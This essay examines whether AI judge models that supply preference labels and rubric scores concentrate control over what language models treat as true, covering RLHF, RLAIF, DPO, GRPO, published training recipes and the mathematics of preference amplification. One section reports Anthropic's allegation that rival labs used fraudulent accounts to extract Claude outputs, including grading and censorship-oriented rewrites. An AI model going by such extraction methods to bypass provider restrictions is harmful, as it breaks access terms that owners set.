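# Whether AI-generated preference labels concentrate control over what language models treat as true

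## How model judgements replace human raters, and what control over truth would require

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Its developer then fine-tunes it to answer questions and follow instructions in ways people find useful. Much of this fine-tuning uses preference labels, which mark one of two answers to the same prompt as better. In the first systems of this kind, people gave all the labels. Language models, called judges in this role, now give many of them, mostly to reduce cost. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of an online textbook, Lambert puts the 2026 cost of a human label at a dollar or more and that of a label from a frontier model at less than a cent.

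A preference label on a factual question is in effect a judgement about what is true. If a few companies own the judge models that many developers use, the errors and biases of those judges might pass into the developers' own models. Whether this happens depends heavily on what information the judge is given, how its judgement is turned into a training signal, and where the fact in question comes from.

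### From ranked answers to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure that most later work copies or modifies. The team at OpenAI fine-tuned its GPT-3 model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to produce InstructGPT. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they trained GPT-3 to imitate example answers that about 40 contractors had written for some 13,000 prompts.

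Next, the developer samples several answers to one prompt from the model, and a rater ranks them. InstructGPT's raters ranked 4 to 9 answers at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, includes a real pair of answers that shows how little a preference label records. A user asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an open model from Google, gave only the name Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The human rater preferred GPT-4's answer, which was correct, since Ramaphosa had replaced Zuma in February 2018. But the label records only that preference, not whether the rater chose the answer for the name, the length or the polite caveat.

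A reward model turns such labels into numbers. It is a language model with its final layer swapped for one that outputs a single score, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula of 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A beats B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the Ramaphosa answer scores 2 and the Zuma answer scores 0, the formula gives the Ramaphosa answer an 88 per cent chance of winning. Adding 5 to both scores leaves that chance unchanged, so the labels determine only the differences between scores, not an absolute level of quality or truth. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)), averaged over all pairs. The model can lower this loss by using any feature that tends to separate winners from losers, and correctness is one of many such features.

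In the last step the SFT model becomes the policy, the model in training. It answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards the answers that scored well. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update. Liu and colleagues write the objective as

maximise E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(policy ‖ reference model)

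where the second term penalises the policy for drifting from the SFT model and τ sets the weight of the penalty.

### The step that AI feedback changes

No person reads the answers in that last step. The reward model scores them all, and people supply only the labels used to train it. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the company Anthropic (2022) took this as a sign that RLHF had already moved part of the way towards machine supervision. They had a model supply labels too, a procedure they named reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). RLAIF changes the source of the comparisons and can leave the later steps unchanged.

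Bai and colleagues wanted to train an assistant to avoid harm without using human labels for harm. They first generated examples for it to imitate. A model answered a prompt designed to provoke harmful content, and they then instructed it to criticise its answer using a written principle and to rewrite the answer accordingly. They drew the principle at random from a list of 16, ran four rounds of revision for each of 182,831 prompts, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the results. On inspection, the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers.

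The fine-tuned model then gave two answers to a prompt. A separate feedback model received the conversation, a principle, and the two answers as options (A) and (B), in a prompt that ended where the chosen letter would go. The feedback model's probabilities for the two letters became the label. Human raters still judged helpfulness. The reward model learned from their 135,296 comparisons and from 182,831 machine comparisons for harmlessness.

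The first version of Constitutional AI had a model judge harmlessness, which is different from truth, so it did not give the model general authority over facts. However, a developer can extend the method to facts by changing one line of text to add a principle such as Lambert's example, "Is the answer truthful?"

A developer can also ask an existing model which answer is better without giving it a constitution. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) did this at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. Their prompt contains, in order, task instructions, optional worked examples, the text with two candidate answers, and an ending such as "Preferred Response=". They took the judge's probabilities for the tokens "1" and "2" and rescaled them to sum to one. Judges tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so they presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results. The smallest judge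 they tried picked the same position both times for 56 per cent of pairs, while the largest did so for 18 per cent.

In an invented example using the South African question, the judge gives the Ramaphosa answer a probability of 0.94 when it appears first and 0.86 when it appears second. Averaging the two gives a label of 0.90 for that answer and 0.10 for the other. The reward model fits this label exactly when its scores for the two answers differ by ln(0.90 / 0.10), about 2.2. A human rater's choice would have been recorded only as 1 and 0, whereas the machine label also includes the judge's degree of confidence. Lee and colleagues remark that training a reward model on such labels is a form of distillation, the training of one model on another's output.

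Suppose a judge's training text ended in 2017, and its prompt contains the question and two answers but no almanac. The judge could well assign 0.90 to Zuma, and the reward model would fit that label just as closely.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the reward model from this chain but keeps the label. It trains the policy on the pairs themselves, by minimising

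−log σ( β log[π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x)] − β log[π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x)] )

Here w is the winning answer, l the losing one, π the policy, π_ref the reference model, and β a constant that controls how far the policy may move from the reference model. The expression has the Bradley-Terry form, but it replaces the reward score with the factor by which the policy has made an answer more or less probable than the reference model did. Each label therefore raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, whether the winner names Ramaphosa or Zuma. The judge labels the answers before training starts, so the method takes little compute. Public collections of machine labels such as UltraFeedback and training recipes such as Tülu 3 helped to spread it.

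### An early head-to-head trial

Lee and colleagues used 2023 models to test whether machine labels could replace human ones, which was still an open question. They trained one version of a small model, PaLM 2 XS, on human labels and another on labels from the much larger PaLM 2 L. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, holding a helpful conversation and holding a harmless one. For the first two, human evaluators ranked the answers. Longer answers tend to win such comparisons, so Lee and colleagues also estimated what the win rates would have been at equal length.

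| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF preferred to SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF preferred to SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

On the harmless task, the evaluators judged each answer separately. They rated 64 per cent of the SFT model's answers harmless, compared with 76 per cent after RLHF and 88 per cent after RLAIF. Length explains a good part of the gain in summaries, but it has little effect on the comparison between human and AI labels. The two tied on two tasks, and AI labels did better on the harmless task.

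The judge's labels did not have to match human labels closely for this. With the best prompts, PaLM 2 L agreed with the human choice on 78 per cent of summary pairs, but on about 69 per cent of helpful pairs and 72 per cent of harmless ones. Lee and colleagues compared the first figure with the 73 to 77 per cent rate at which people agree with each other on that dataset. This comparison makes the judge look somewhat better than it should, because they had kept only the summary pairs on which the human rater was highly confident.

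The trial measured preference, and nobody checked the trained models' claims against the facts. The closest it came to testing truth was a small comparison of summaries. Lee and colleagues noticed that the model trained on human labels sometimes invented details, such as an age the post never mentioned, where the model trained on AI labels did not. When evaluators ranked 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence, the difference between the models was not statistically significant. In both this trial and the Anthropic study, the judge and the policy came from the same company and model family, so neither shows what happens when one developer's judge trains another developer's model.

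Although they recommended the method, Lee and colleagues warned that biases in an off-the-shelf judge may carry over into its labels, and that the trained model may then amplify them. They had not measured this risk, but they stated the concern about transferred judgements plainly. They held that trained human experts should remain the gold standard in fields such as medicine, law and employment.

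### Judges that score during training

A reward model learns from the initial policy's answers, so its scores become less reliable as training makes the policy's answers less like those. Lee and colleagues avoided this by dropping the reward model and having the judge score answers directly during training. They asked it to rate each answer from 1 to 10, weighted each rating by the probability the judge gave it, and rescaled the resulting mean, Σ i · P(i), to between −1 and 1. For dialogue, the prompt asked for a single rating of helpfulness and honesty together. Evaluators preferred the resulting model to the SFT baseline 74 per cent of the time on summaries and 66 per cent on helpful dialogue. In the dialogue case, the policy started as the same model as the judge.

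Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses such scores. The model being trained generates several answers to one prompt, and the judge scores each. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each score and usually divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. It then updates the model to make answers that scored above the mean more probable and those below it less probable.

Suppose a model answers the South African question 16 times, giving Ramaphosa 12 times and Zuma 4 times, and an up-to-date judge scores each Ramaphosa answer 1 and each Zuma answer 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each Ramaphosa answer receives a push of +0.58 and each Zuma answer one of −1.73. With the outdated judge the signs reverse, and each Zuma answer receives +1.73. Rewarded answers get a larger push when they are rarer. If all 16 answers are Ramaphosa, every score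 is the same, so no judge can move the model on this point. A judge can only select among statements the policy already makes, unless it also writes text for the policy to imitate, as in the revision stage of Constitutional AI.

A bare score from 1 to 10 leaves the judge to decide what counts. A rubric spells that out. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, distinguish a constitution, whose criteria apply to every prompt, from a rubric, which lists criteria for one prompt or one field. They note that developers feed rubric scores to PPO, DPO and GRPO alike. Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, describe the common form. The judge returns a yes or no, v, for each criterion, each criterion has a weight w, and the reward is

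s = Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ

A rubric for the South African question might have three items: the answer names Cyril Ramaphosa (weight 5), mentions that office-holders change (weight 2), and keeps to one sentence (weight 1). GPT-4's answer would meet the first two and score 7/8. The bare answer "Jacob Zuma" would meet only the third and score 1/8.

Calling a judge during training multiplies the number of judgements it makes. Rezaei and colleagues set up a GRPO run with 12,519 medical prompts, 16 answers per prompt and five passes through the data, so the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, had to grade about a million answers. The policies were open models from the Qwen series of the Chinese company Alibaba, so in this case one company's model did shape another's. Rezaei and colleagues looked for a method without a judge partly because, they observe, a reward of this kind inherits the judge's idiosyncrasies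 and biases.

### Where the fact comes from

The first criterion in the invented rubric contains the decisive fact, so the judge needs to know nothing about South Africa and only has to check whether a name appears. The person or model that wrote the criterion has already settled the question. How developers produce rubrics therefore matters a great deal, and Lambert prints two prompts for generating them that differ in whether they supply an answer. One asks a model to write between 7 and 20 criteria for a science question and gives it a reference answer to treat as ideal. The other gives it only the user's prompt, so any fact in the rubric comes from the model that writes it.

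Some rubric criteria leave the judge to determine what is accurate. A rubric that Lambert reproduces, for a request about museum artefacts, requires the response to communicate information clearly and accurately but does not list the correct facts. A judge can apply such a criterion only by using what it retained from its own training, as it does when it compares two answers to an open question with nothing else in the prompt.

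Judges have less influence over what counts as true in other tasks. When a judge compares summaries, the original text is in the prompt, so a careful reader can spot an invented detail, such as a person's age. When software can check an answer, as with a sum or code that has tests, developers often use a program instead of a judge to check the result and issue the reward. Rezaei and colleagues credit this method with much of the recent progress on such tasks, but they also list areas where it does not work, including clinical advice, scientific exposition and creative writing.

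A reference answer narrows a judge's discretion but shifts the decision to the reference's author, which may itself be a language model. Judges could therefore exercise power of their own only on open-ended questions with no reference answer, source text or test, a smaller range than the number of machine labels would suggest. Unfortunately, most of the statements that people dispute probably fall within that range.

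### The human baseline and the five conditions

Developers have always had some control over RLHF with human raters. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues chose contractors partly by how often they agreed with the researchers on a trial task. The researchers also wrote the labelling instructions and ruled on doubtful cases in a shared chat room. They asked raters to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of it in the final evaluation. They acknowledged that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of its labellers and, through the instructions, those of OpenAI.

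Bai and colleagues similarly defend written principles by arguing that every developer has to choose some principles, even if they stay hidden or implicit, and that a short list is easier to inspect than tens of thousands of private labels. That is a fair argument about values, but it is weaker for facts, because a judge's factual beliefs aren't listed anywhere.

Machine labels differ from human labels in their pattern of error. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time, so other raters' labels often offset one rater's mistake. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while machine labels have little noise but much bias. Collecting more labels averages out noise but does not reduce bias. Lambert also reports that large developers still prize human data as a competitive advantage, so the replacement of human raters is far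 from complete.

The other difference is reach. OpenAI's instruction sheet governed OpenAI's models. A developer who rents a judge from another company still writes the prompt or the rubric, but the judge's knowledge and leanings come from training that the renter did not do and usually cannot inspect. The claim that machine labels concentrate control over truth is a claim about this extra reach, and it holds only if five conditions do:

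1. A small number of models, in the hands of few owners, supply most of the labels and scores with which other developers train.
2. Those models agree on which disputed statements are true, and when they err they tend to err together.
3. Their labels change what the trained models assert, and not merely the tone, length or layout of the answers.
4. Models from different developers grow alike because of those labels, and not simply because they learned from the same text.
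5. The owner of a judge can use this influence on purpose to push other developers' models towards statements of its choosing.

The second condition matters a great deal once there is more than one judge. Dung and Mai (2025) calculate in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that ten safety measures that each fail one time in ten will all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if the failures coincide perfectly. Similarly, a falsehood seldom gets past several judges whose errors are independent, but ten judges with identical errors are no better than one.

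Some of these conditions can hold without the others. If the first four held without the fifth, models would share mistakes that nobody had chosen. That would be a serious reliability problem, but it would hardly amount to control. A company that met only the third and fifth conditions, and only for its own models, would have about as much influence over what those models assert as OpenAI had over its own when it used 40 contractors and a set of instructions.

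## Which models do the labelling in published training recipes

Labelling can concentrate control over what language models treat as true only if there are few labellers. Published training recipes often name the model that judged the answers, so they provide a partial test of this condition. In the best-known open recipes of 2023 and 2024, that model came from OpenAI. By 2026, some large developers were using their own models as judges, while others still did not name theirs.

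### The open datasets that GPT-4 labelled

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) built *UltraFeedback* to give builders of open models a large supply of preference data. They gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and assembled a pool of 17 models, from GPT-4 and Google's Bard to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. For each prompt, they drew four models at random and collected one answer from each. GPT-4 then scored the four answers side by side, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a reason for each score. This produced 255,864 scored answers and about 340,000 preference pairs.

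In UltraFeedback, truthfulness meant agreement with the instructions and with real-world knowledge, and honesty meant admitting uncertainty. Cui and colleagues mention reference answers for only two of their sources, TruthfulQA and FLAN. About 40,000 prompts came from three other collections, and for those GPT-4 presumably had only its own knowledge to rely on. GPT-4 also graded its own answers, which would have been among the four for nearly a quarter of the prompts, since four models were drawn from 17.

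Cui and colleagues measured how often people agreed with GPT-4 by asking three students to judge 400 pairs of answers, marking each a win, tie or loss. Random choices would agree a third of the time. GPT-4 agreed with a single student 59.7 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the students agreed with each other (55 to 58 per cent), and with the students' majority verdict 68.6 per cent. Only 100 of the 400 pairs came from UltraFeedback, so the figures are better evidence about GPT-4 as a judge than about the dataset.

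GPT-4 and the students disagreed on reasoning questions. An expert worked out the correct answers, and the resulting tally of wins, ties and losses closely matched the students' verdicts. GPT-4 had marked the trained model down too often. Cui and colleagues also had Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet judge 266 of the pairs. On all three sets of test prompts, GPT-4 and Claude gave win rates that differed from the students' in the same direction. The samples are small, but the results hint that a second company's judge may not correct the first one's errors.

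Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, checked five open preference datasets with a separate reward model. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, the reward model scored the chosen answer above the rejected one in only 70 to 80 per cent of pairs. This suggests that a different judge would have reversed a fifth or more of the labels, but it doesn't give an error rate, because the reward model can be wrong too. Djuhera and colleagues also found that 49 per cent of UltraFeedback's prompts seek information, so factual judgement is a large part of the labeller's work.

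Developers have widely adopted the UltraFeedback approach, in which a judge scores answers from a pool of models and the developer turns the scores into preference pairs. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) list Zephyr, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 as models trained with data of this kind.

### Tülu 3 and the choice of judge

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), updated the method. The team replaced older models in the answer pool and added answers from the model they were about to train. The pool had 22 models, according to slides for Lambert's RLHF Book. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 on UltraFeedback's four criteria. The team averaged the four ratings, chose the highest-scoring answer as the winner, and picked the loser at random from the lower-scoring ones.

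Averaging the scores limits how much the judge's assessment of the facts affects the label. In an invented example, a fluent answer naming Jacob Zuma as South Africa's president gets 2 for truthfulness, 4 for honesty and 5 for each of the other two criteria, an average of 4.0. A curt answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa gets 5, 4, 3 and 3, an average of 3.75. The label favours the false answer even though the judge scored it lower for truthfulness.

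The final collection held 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter one. Nearly 20,000 of the smaller model's pairs needed no rating. For these, GPT-4o rewrote a prompt to relax one of its requirements, and the answer to the rewritten prompt was automatically labelled the worse one. These pairs teach a model to follow instructions and have little to do with facts.

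Cost explains much of the appeal of AI labels. At Lambert's price of a dollar or more per human label, 271,409 pairs would cost over $270,000. GPT-4o gave up to 16 ratings per prompt, which would cost about $43,000 in total even at a cent each. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM Post-Training*, an interview with Lambert, human preference data was too expensive for Ai2 even with the backing of a billionaire's estate.

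Ai2 could have used a judge other than GPT-4o, however. Lambert and colleagues had five judges label the same 10,000 prompts and answers, then trained a separate model on each set of labels.

| Judge | Owner | Average over 12 benchmarks | TruthfulQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 57.3 | 56.1 | 30.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 57.2 | 56.0 | 30.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 57.0 | 55.7 | 30.1 |
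| GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | 56.9 | 55.4 | 30.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta | 56.6 | 55.5 | 30.2 |

The Tülu 3 team chose GPT-4o as its judge because it was easy to use, fast in bulk and cheaper per request. Llama 3.1 405B did practically as well, and developers can download it and run it without Meta's involvement. OpenAI's role as labeller for the open community therefore rested on convenience, which gives it much less power than it would have if nobody could replace its judge. But the similar scores could also mean that the five judges tested gave much the same labels, in which case switching to another company's judge would change little. The benchmarks used in the comparison consist of questions with settled answers, so they can't show whether the judges would have differed on disputed ones.

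Developers have also been able to use models built only for judging. Lambert lists several, including Prometheus and Auto-J, but notes that few documented training recipes use them, because the leading general models already receive extensive training as judges.

### From outside judges to in-house ones

At least part of Ai2's later training data consisted of answer pairs that no judge had labelled. Melikidze and colleagues report that Ai2's OLMo 3 and the small open model SmolLM3 were both trained using pairs in which one answer came from a large model and the other from a small model in the same family, and the large model's answer was automatically marked as better. A developer who uses such pairs still depends on whoever made the two models.

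The Chinese company DeepSeek still uses a model to judge answers, but the judge is now the model being trained. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a recipe without the usual reward model that outputs a single score. For tasks that software cannot check, DeepSeek uses a generative reward model, a language model that evaluates answers in words, and guides it with rubrics. Reinforcement learning trains the same network to answer and to judge at the same time, with only a small set of human annotations.

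No other company's model contributes to these grades, so for DeepSeek the change works against concentration. It also removes an independent check. If the network has learned that Zuma is president, and neither the rubric nor the human annotations cover the question, it would tend to give that answer and then approve it when grading. An outside judge with more recent knowledge could correct the mistake. When every developer uses its own model as the judge, errors should vary more between companies and be harder to remove within each one.

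*GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, describes a mixture of fixed rules, trained reward models and generative reward models, without naming the judges. The developers count factual errors and invented knowledge among the first things to eliminate. To choose hard problems in mathematics and science, they kept those that their previous model rarely solved but that stronger models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, could solve. This use of outside models matters more for GLM-5's skills than for its views on disputed facts. The developers also added answers by human experts as examples of style and quality, because training purely on model output tends to produce verbose and formulaic text.

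Both companies finish with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and a teacher model supplies a probability for every token of it. In GLM-5, the push on each token is

A = log( π_teacher(token) / π_student(token) )

If the student gives "Jacob" a probability of 0.25 as the president's first name and the teacher gives it 0.05, then writing "Jacob" earns ln(0.05/0.25), or −1.61. If "Cyril" has a probability of 0.75 from the student and 0.95 from the teacher, writing it earns +0.24. The teacher's belief about the president passes to the student without anyone comparing two answers. GLM-5's teachers are its own earlier checkpoints. DeepSeek trains more than ten specialists, for fields such as mathematics and coding, and minimises

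Σ wᵢ · KL(student ‖ expert i)

over the whole vocabulary at each position, where wᵢ is the weight of each expert.

This method favours in-house teachers because a developer can pay for a judge's verdicts but needs the model itself to copy its full probabilities. Lambert points out in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in his newsletter Interconnects, that companies renting out models do not expose the information that distillation in this technical sense requires.

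The table below lists these recipes alongside others described by Lambert and by Melikidze and colleagues. It includes teachers as well as judges because both supply part of the training signal.

| Recipe | Labeller or teacher | Whose model | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (2024) | GPT-4o | OpenAI | Ratings on four criteria, including truthfulness |
| OLMo 2 (2025) | A judge scoring a pool of answers | Not named by Melikidze and colleagues | Which answer wins |
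| OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 (2025), only the pairs made without a judge | None | A single model family writes both answers | Nothing case by case: the larger model always wins |
| Qwen3 (2025) | Teacher models | Not named by Lambert | Token probabilities |
| Nemotron Nano 3 and Llama-Nemotron | People, through the company Scale AI, and language models | Not named by Lambert | Preferences and other feedback |
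| MiMo-V2-Flash (2026) | Several specialist teachers | Xiaomi | Token probabilities |
| GLM-5 (2026) | Rules, reward models and judges; earlier checkpoints as teachers | Judges not named; teachers are Zhipu AI's | Factual errors, style and task quality; token probabilities |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | The model in training; more than ten specialist teachers | DeepSeek | Rubric scores; token probabilities |
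| Composer 2.5 | The model in training | Cursor, building on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 | Whether the model's work contains common coding bugs |
| Medical rubric run by Rezaei and colleagues (2026) | GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | Whether an answer meets each criterion |

The two recipes with a named outside judge came from research projects and used OpenAI's models. The commercial developers that identify a judge or teacher use their own models, although Cursor built its model from another company's.

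This is only weak evidence that developers are moving labelling in-house, because it comes from comparing different organisations at different dates. None of these recipes shows a developer replacing an outside judge with its own. *DeepSeek-V4* contrasts its method with reward models trained on human labels, so the new judge in that recipe replaces traditional human labelling.

### What closed laboratories disclose

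Djuhera and colleagues observe that developers of most frontier models do not disclose their preference pairs. Lambert and colleagues report that in November 2024, none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, had publicly released post-training data.

Outsiders therefore know only general facts. According to Lambert, Anthropic uses Constitutional AI for its Claude models, so it has one of its own models apply written principles. In a blog post on his own release, also titled *Tülu 3*, Lambert writes that closed laboratories train extensively on answers from their own models because this works well and avoids the legal risk of distilling from a competitor's model such as GPT-4.

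Developers still use human labels. In an earlier Interconnects article, Lambert estimated that Meta probably spent $10 million to $20 million or more on preference data for one model, based partly on published figures for Llama 2 and partly on rumour. In his textbook he advises newcomers to start with AI feedback, but he expects larger operations to add human feedback eventually. He also cites research in which the best results came from sending difficult cases to people and the rest to a model.

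Lambert works in the field and talks to people who build these systems, but outsiders can't check his account of closed laboratories. If it is right, the labs with the most users depend least on another company's judge model. The open datasets would then exaggerate OpenAI's reach, because they reflect the choices of developers who could not afford anything else.

### Anthropic's allegation against DeepSeek

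The most direct claim that a large developer secretly used a rival's model to grade answers for training comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges. Anthropic attributes more than 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek and alleges that some of them had Claude grade answers against rubrics, serving as a reward model for reinforcement learning. Its description of the much larger campaigns by Moonshot and MiniMax lists coding, tool use and similar skills as targets and does not mention grading.

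Anthropic also alleges that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive queries, such as questions about dissidents, party leaders or authoritarianism. It infers that DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. If so, DeepSeek set the political line, even though Anthropic owned the model that wrote the text and neither chose nor wanted that use. This counts against assuming that a model's owner decides what other models learn from its output.

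Anthropic based its attributions on network addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners. It expressed high confidence in the attributions but published none of the underlying records. Anthropic also has a stake in the accusations, since it competes with the companies it accuses and argues in the same post for export controls on chips. Neither Anthropic's post nor Lambert's response includes a reply from DeepSeek.

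Lambert accepts that Anthropic has reason for concern but considers DeepSeek's share tiny. In Interconnects, he argues that 150,000 samples are barely a substantive experiment, that a small team was probably trying out rubrics, and that the effect on DeepSeek's next model would be negligible. He thinks it extremely unlikely that Claude scored answers during a live training run, because the access was spread over so many accounts. He estimates a combined 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax, enough to meaningfully improve a model's fine-tuning.

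Other labelling efforts suggest he is right about live scoring. The medical rubric run by Rezaei and colleagues needed about a million gradings, so 150,000 would have covered about 15 per cent of one academic experiment. But 150,000 would be a substantial fixed set of preference labels. Bai and colleagues used fewer human comparisons to train Anthropic's early assistant to be helpful. If most of DeepSeek's exchanges were gradings, they could have trained a reward model of that period. Anthropic does not break the total down by task, so the number of gradings could be anywhere from a handful to nearly all of them.

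### Terms of use

Lambert writes in Interconnects that the terms of rented models have long forbidden distillation for "competitive purposes". Anthropic also offers no commercial access to Claude in China or to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. It lists rubric grading among DeepSeek's violations, so it evidently applies the ban on distillation to a judge's scores as well as to copied answers.

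In principle, such terms limit how far a judge model's opinions spread, because a rival that obeys them must label with people, its own model or another model whose licence allows it. Lambert describes legal caution at closed laboratories, which suggests that the terms do have this effect on large companies.

Smaller developers have had more freedom in practice. Lambert recalls that academics and open-model builders worried a great deal about the terms in 2022 and 2023, but that the worry faded during 2024 and the companies took no action against any of the smaller builders. Much open preference data thus seems to exist because the owners tolerate it. The Cognitive Revolution raises the possibility that Ai2's methods will become unavailable if frontier developers restrict them. Owners can therefore decide who gets labels at all, regardless of how their models judge. They could weaken competitors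 by cutting them off, but their judges would then no longer influence those competitors' models.

### Undisclosed judges and the size of their contribution

The same terms make the documents less reliable. A developer that breaks them has good reason to leave the judge out of its technical report, and a reader cannot tell such an omission from ordinary secrecy. Anthropic could make its allegation only because it had its own service's records. Companies that sell access to judge models therefore know much better than the public how many developers use them, though even they see only prompts and account details and must infer what the customer did with the answers.

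Naming a judge also does not show how much it contributed. Ai2 released the Tülu 3 data, so anyone can count GPT-4o's labels in it. *GLM-5* lists three kinds of reward but does not give their relative weights or state how often a judge, rather than a rule, settled a question of fact. Even a full count of labels would be misleading, because their effects differ so much. Under GRPO, a judge that gives all 16 answers to a prompt the same score has no effect, however many such scores it gives. A few hundred labels on a disputed subject, however, could matter a great deal if nothing else in the training data addressed it.

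## What mathematics and simulation predict when many models share one labeller

A short calculation shows that the standard training objective can turn a slight lean in the labels into a very strong lean in the model. This happens with human labels too, so the effect of sharing one labeller needs a separate calculation.

### How training exaggerates a majority

The policy that best balances reward against the RLHF penalty for drift has a known formula, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive on the way to their own method. For a single prompt, training tries to maximise

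Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

where the sum runs over all possible answers y, and β is the weight of the penalty (τ in the notation of Liu and colleagues). Dividing by −β turns this into something to minimise and moves the reward inside the logarithm:

Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] )

The terms in square brackets do not sum to one, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing them by their total, Z, makes them so, and changes the whole expression only by a constant that the policy cannot affect. What remains is the KL divergence between the policy and the new distribution. A KL divergence is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore

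π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what this implies when raters disagree. If a share p of them prefers answer A to answer B, a Bradley-Terry reward model that fits the labels exactly scores A higher by log(p/(1−p)). Putting that difference into the formula gives

π*(A)/π*(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × (p/(1−p))^(1/β)

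Developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, according to Slocum and colleagues, so training raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give answer A or answer B, and 60 per cent of raters prefer A, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. With β at 0.1, the trained model's odds are 1.5 to the power 10, or about 58 to 1, so it gives answer A 98 per cent of the time.

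| Raters' preference | Share of A at β = 1 | Share of A at β = 0.5 | Share of A at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 : 45 | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60 : 40 | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80 : 20 | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% |

The formula's output changes fastest when the judge's preference is near 50 per cent. If an owner moved the judge's preference for a statement from 45 to 55 per cent, the share of the trained model's answers that made the statement would rise from 12 to 88 per cent. So a small change in the judge might be enough to steer a model on a contested question.

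If the reference model already favours the true answer by more than 58 to 1, a 60:40 lean towards the false one will not overturn that preference at this β. A more confident judge is much harder to offset. The outdated judge in the South African example gave Zuma a probability of 0.90, and the reference model would have to favour Ramaphosa by about 3.5 billion to one for him to remain the preferred answer.

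These figures describe an optimum that real training only approaches. Developers stop after a limited number of updates, and a reward model learns from thousands of prompts at once, so it seldom fits the split on any single question exactly. The 98 per cent is better read as a sign of which way training pushes a model than as a forecast for a particular one.

### Opinions, facts and a proposed fix

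The derivation does not depend on who gave the labels. Slocum and colleagues wrote it for a population of human raters, and they tested the diversity of chat answers on models trained with human labels. An 80:20 split among people has the same effect as an 80:20 split in a judge's probabilities, so this kind of exaggeration is not an argument against machine labels as such. Machine labels can make it worse, though, because when a judge always picks the same answer, the fitted gap in reward has no finite limit and the policy keeps moving until training ends.

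Whether exaggeration does harm depends on the question. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55 per cent choose a higher minimum wage and three other policies get 20, 15 and 10 per cent. If β is 0.1 and the model starts out equally likely to give each answer, the formula predicts that it will choose the minimum wage more than 99.99 per cent of the time. Its users would almost never see the other three policies, even though 45 per cent of respondents chose one of them.

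On factual questions, exaggerating the majority view is often desirable. Rafailov and colleagues observe that a model should know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but should not assert it half the time. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that raters disagree on 37 per cent of comparisons in the human dataset they used, that much of this disagreement is probably random error, and that overweighting the majority removes such error much as a vote would. But the same exponent that removes careless mistakes can also erase a legitimate minority view.

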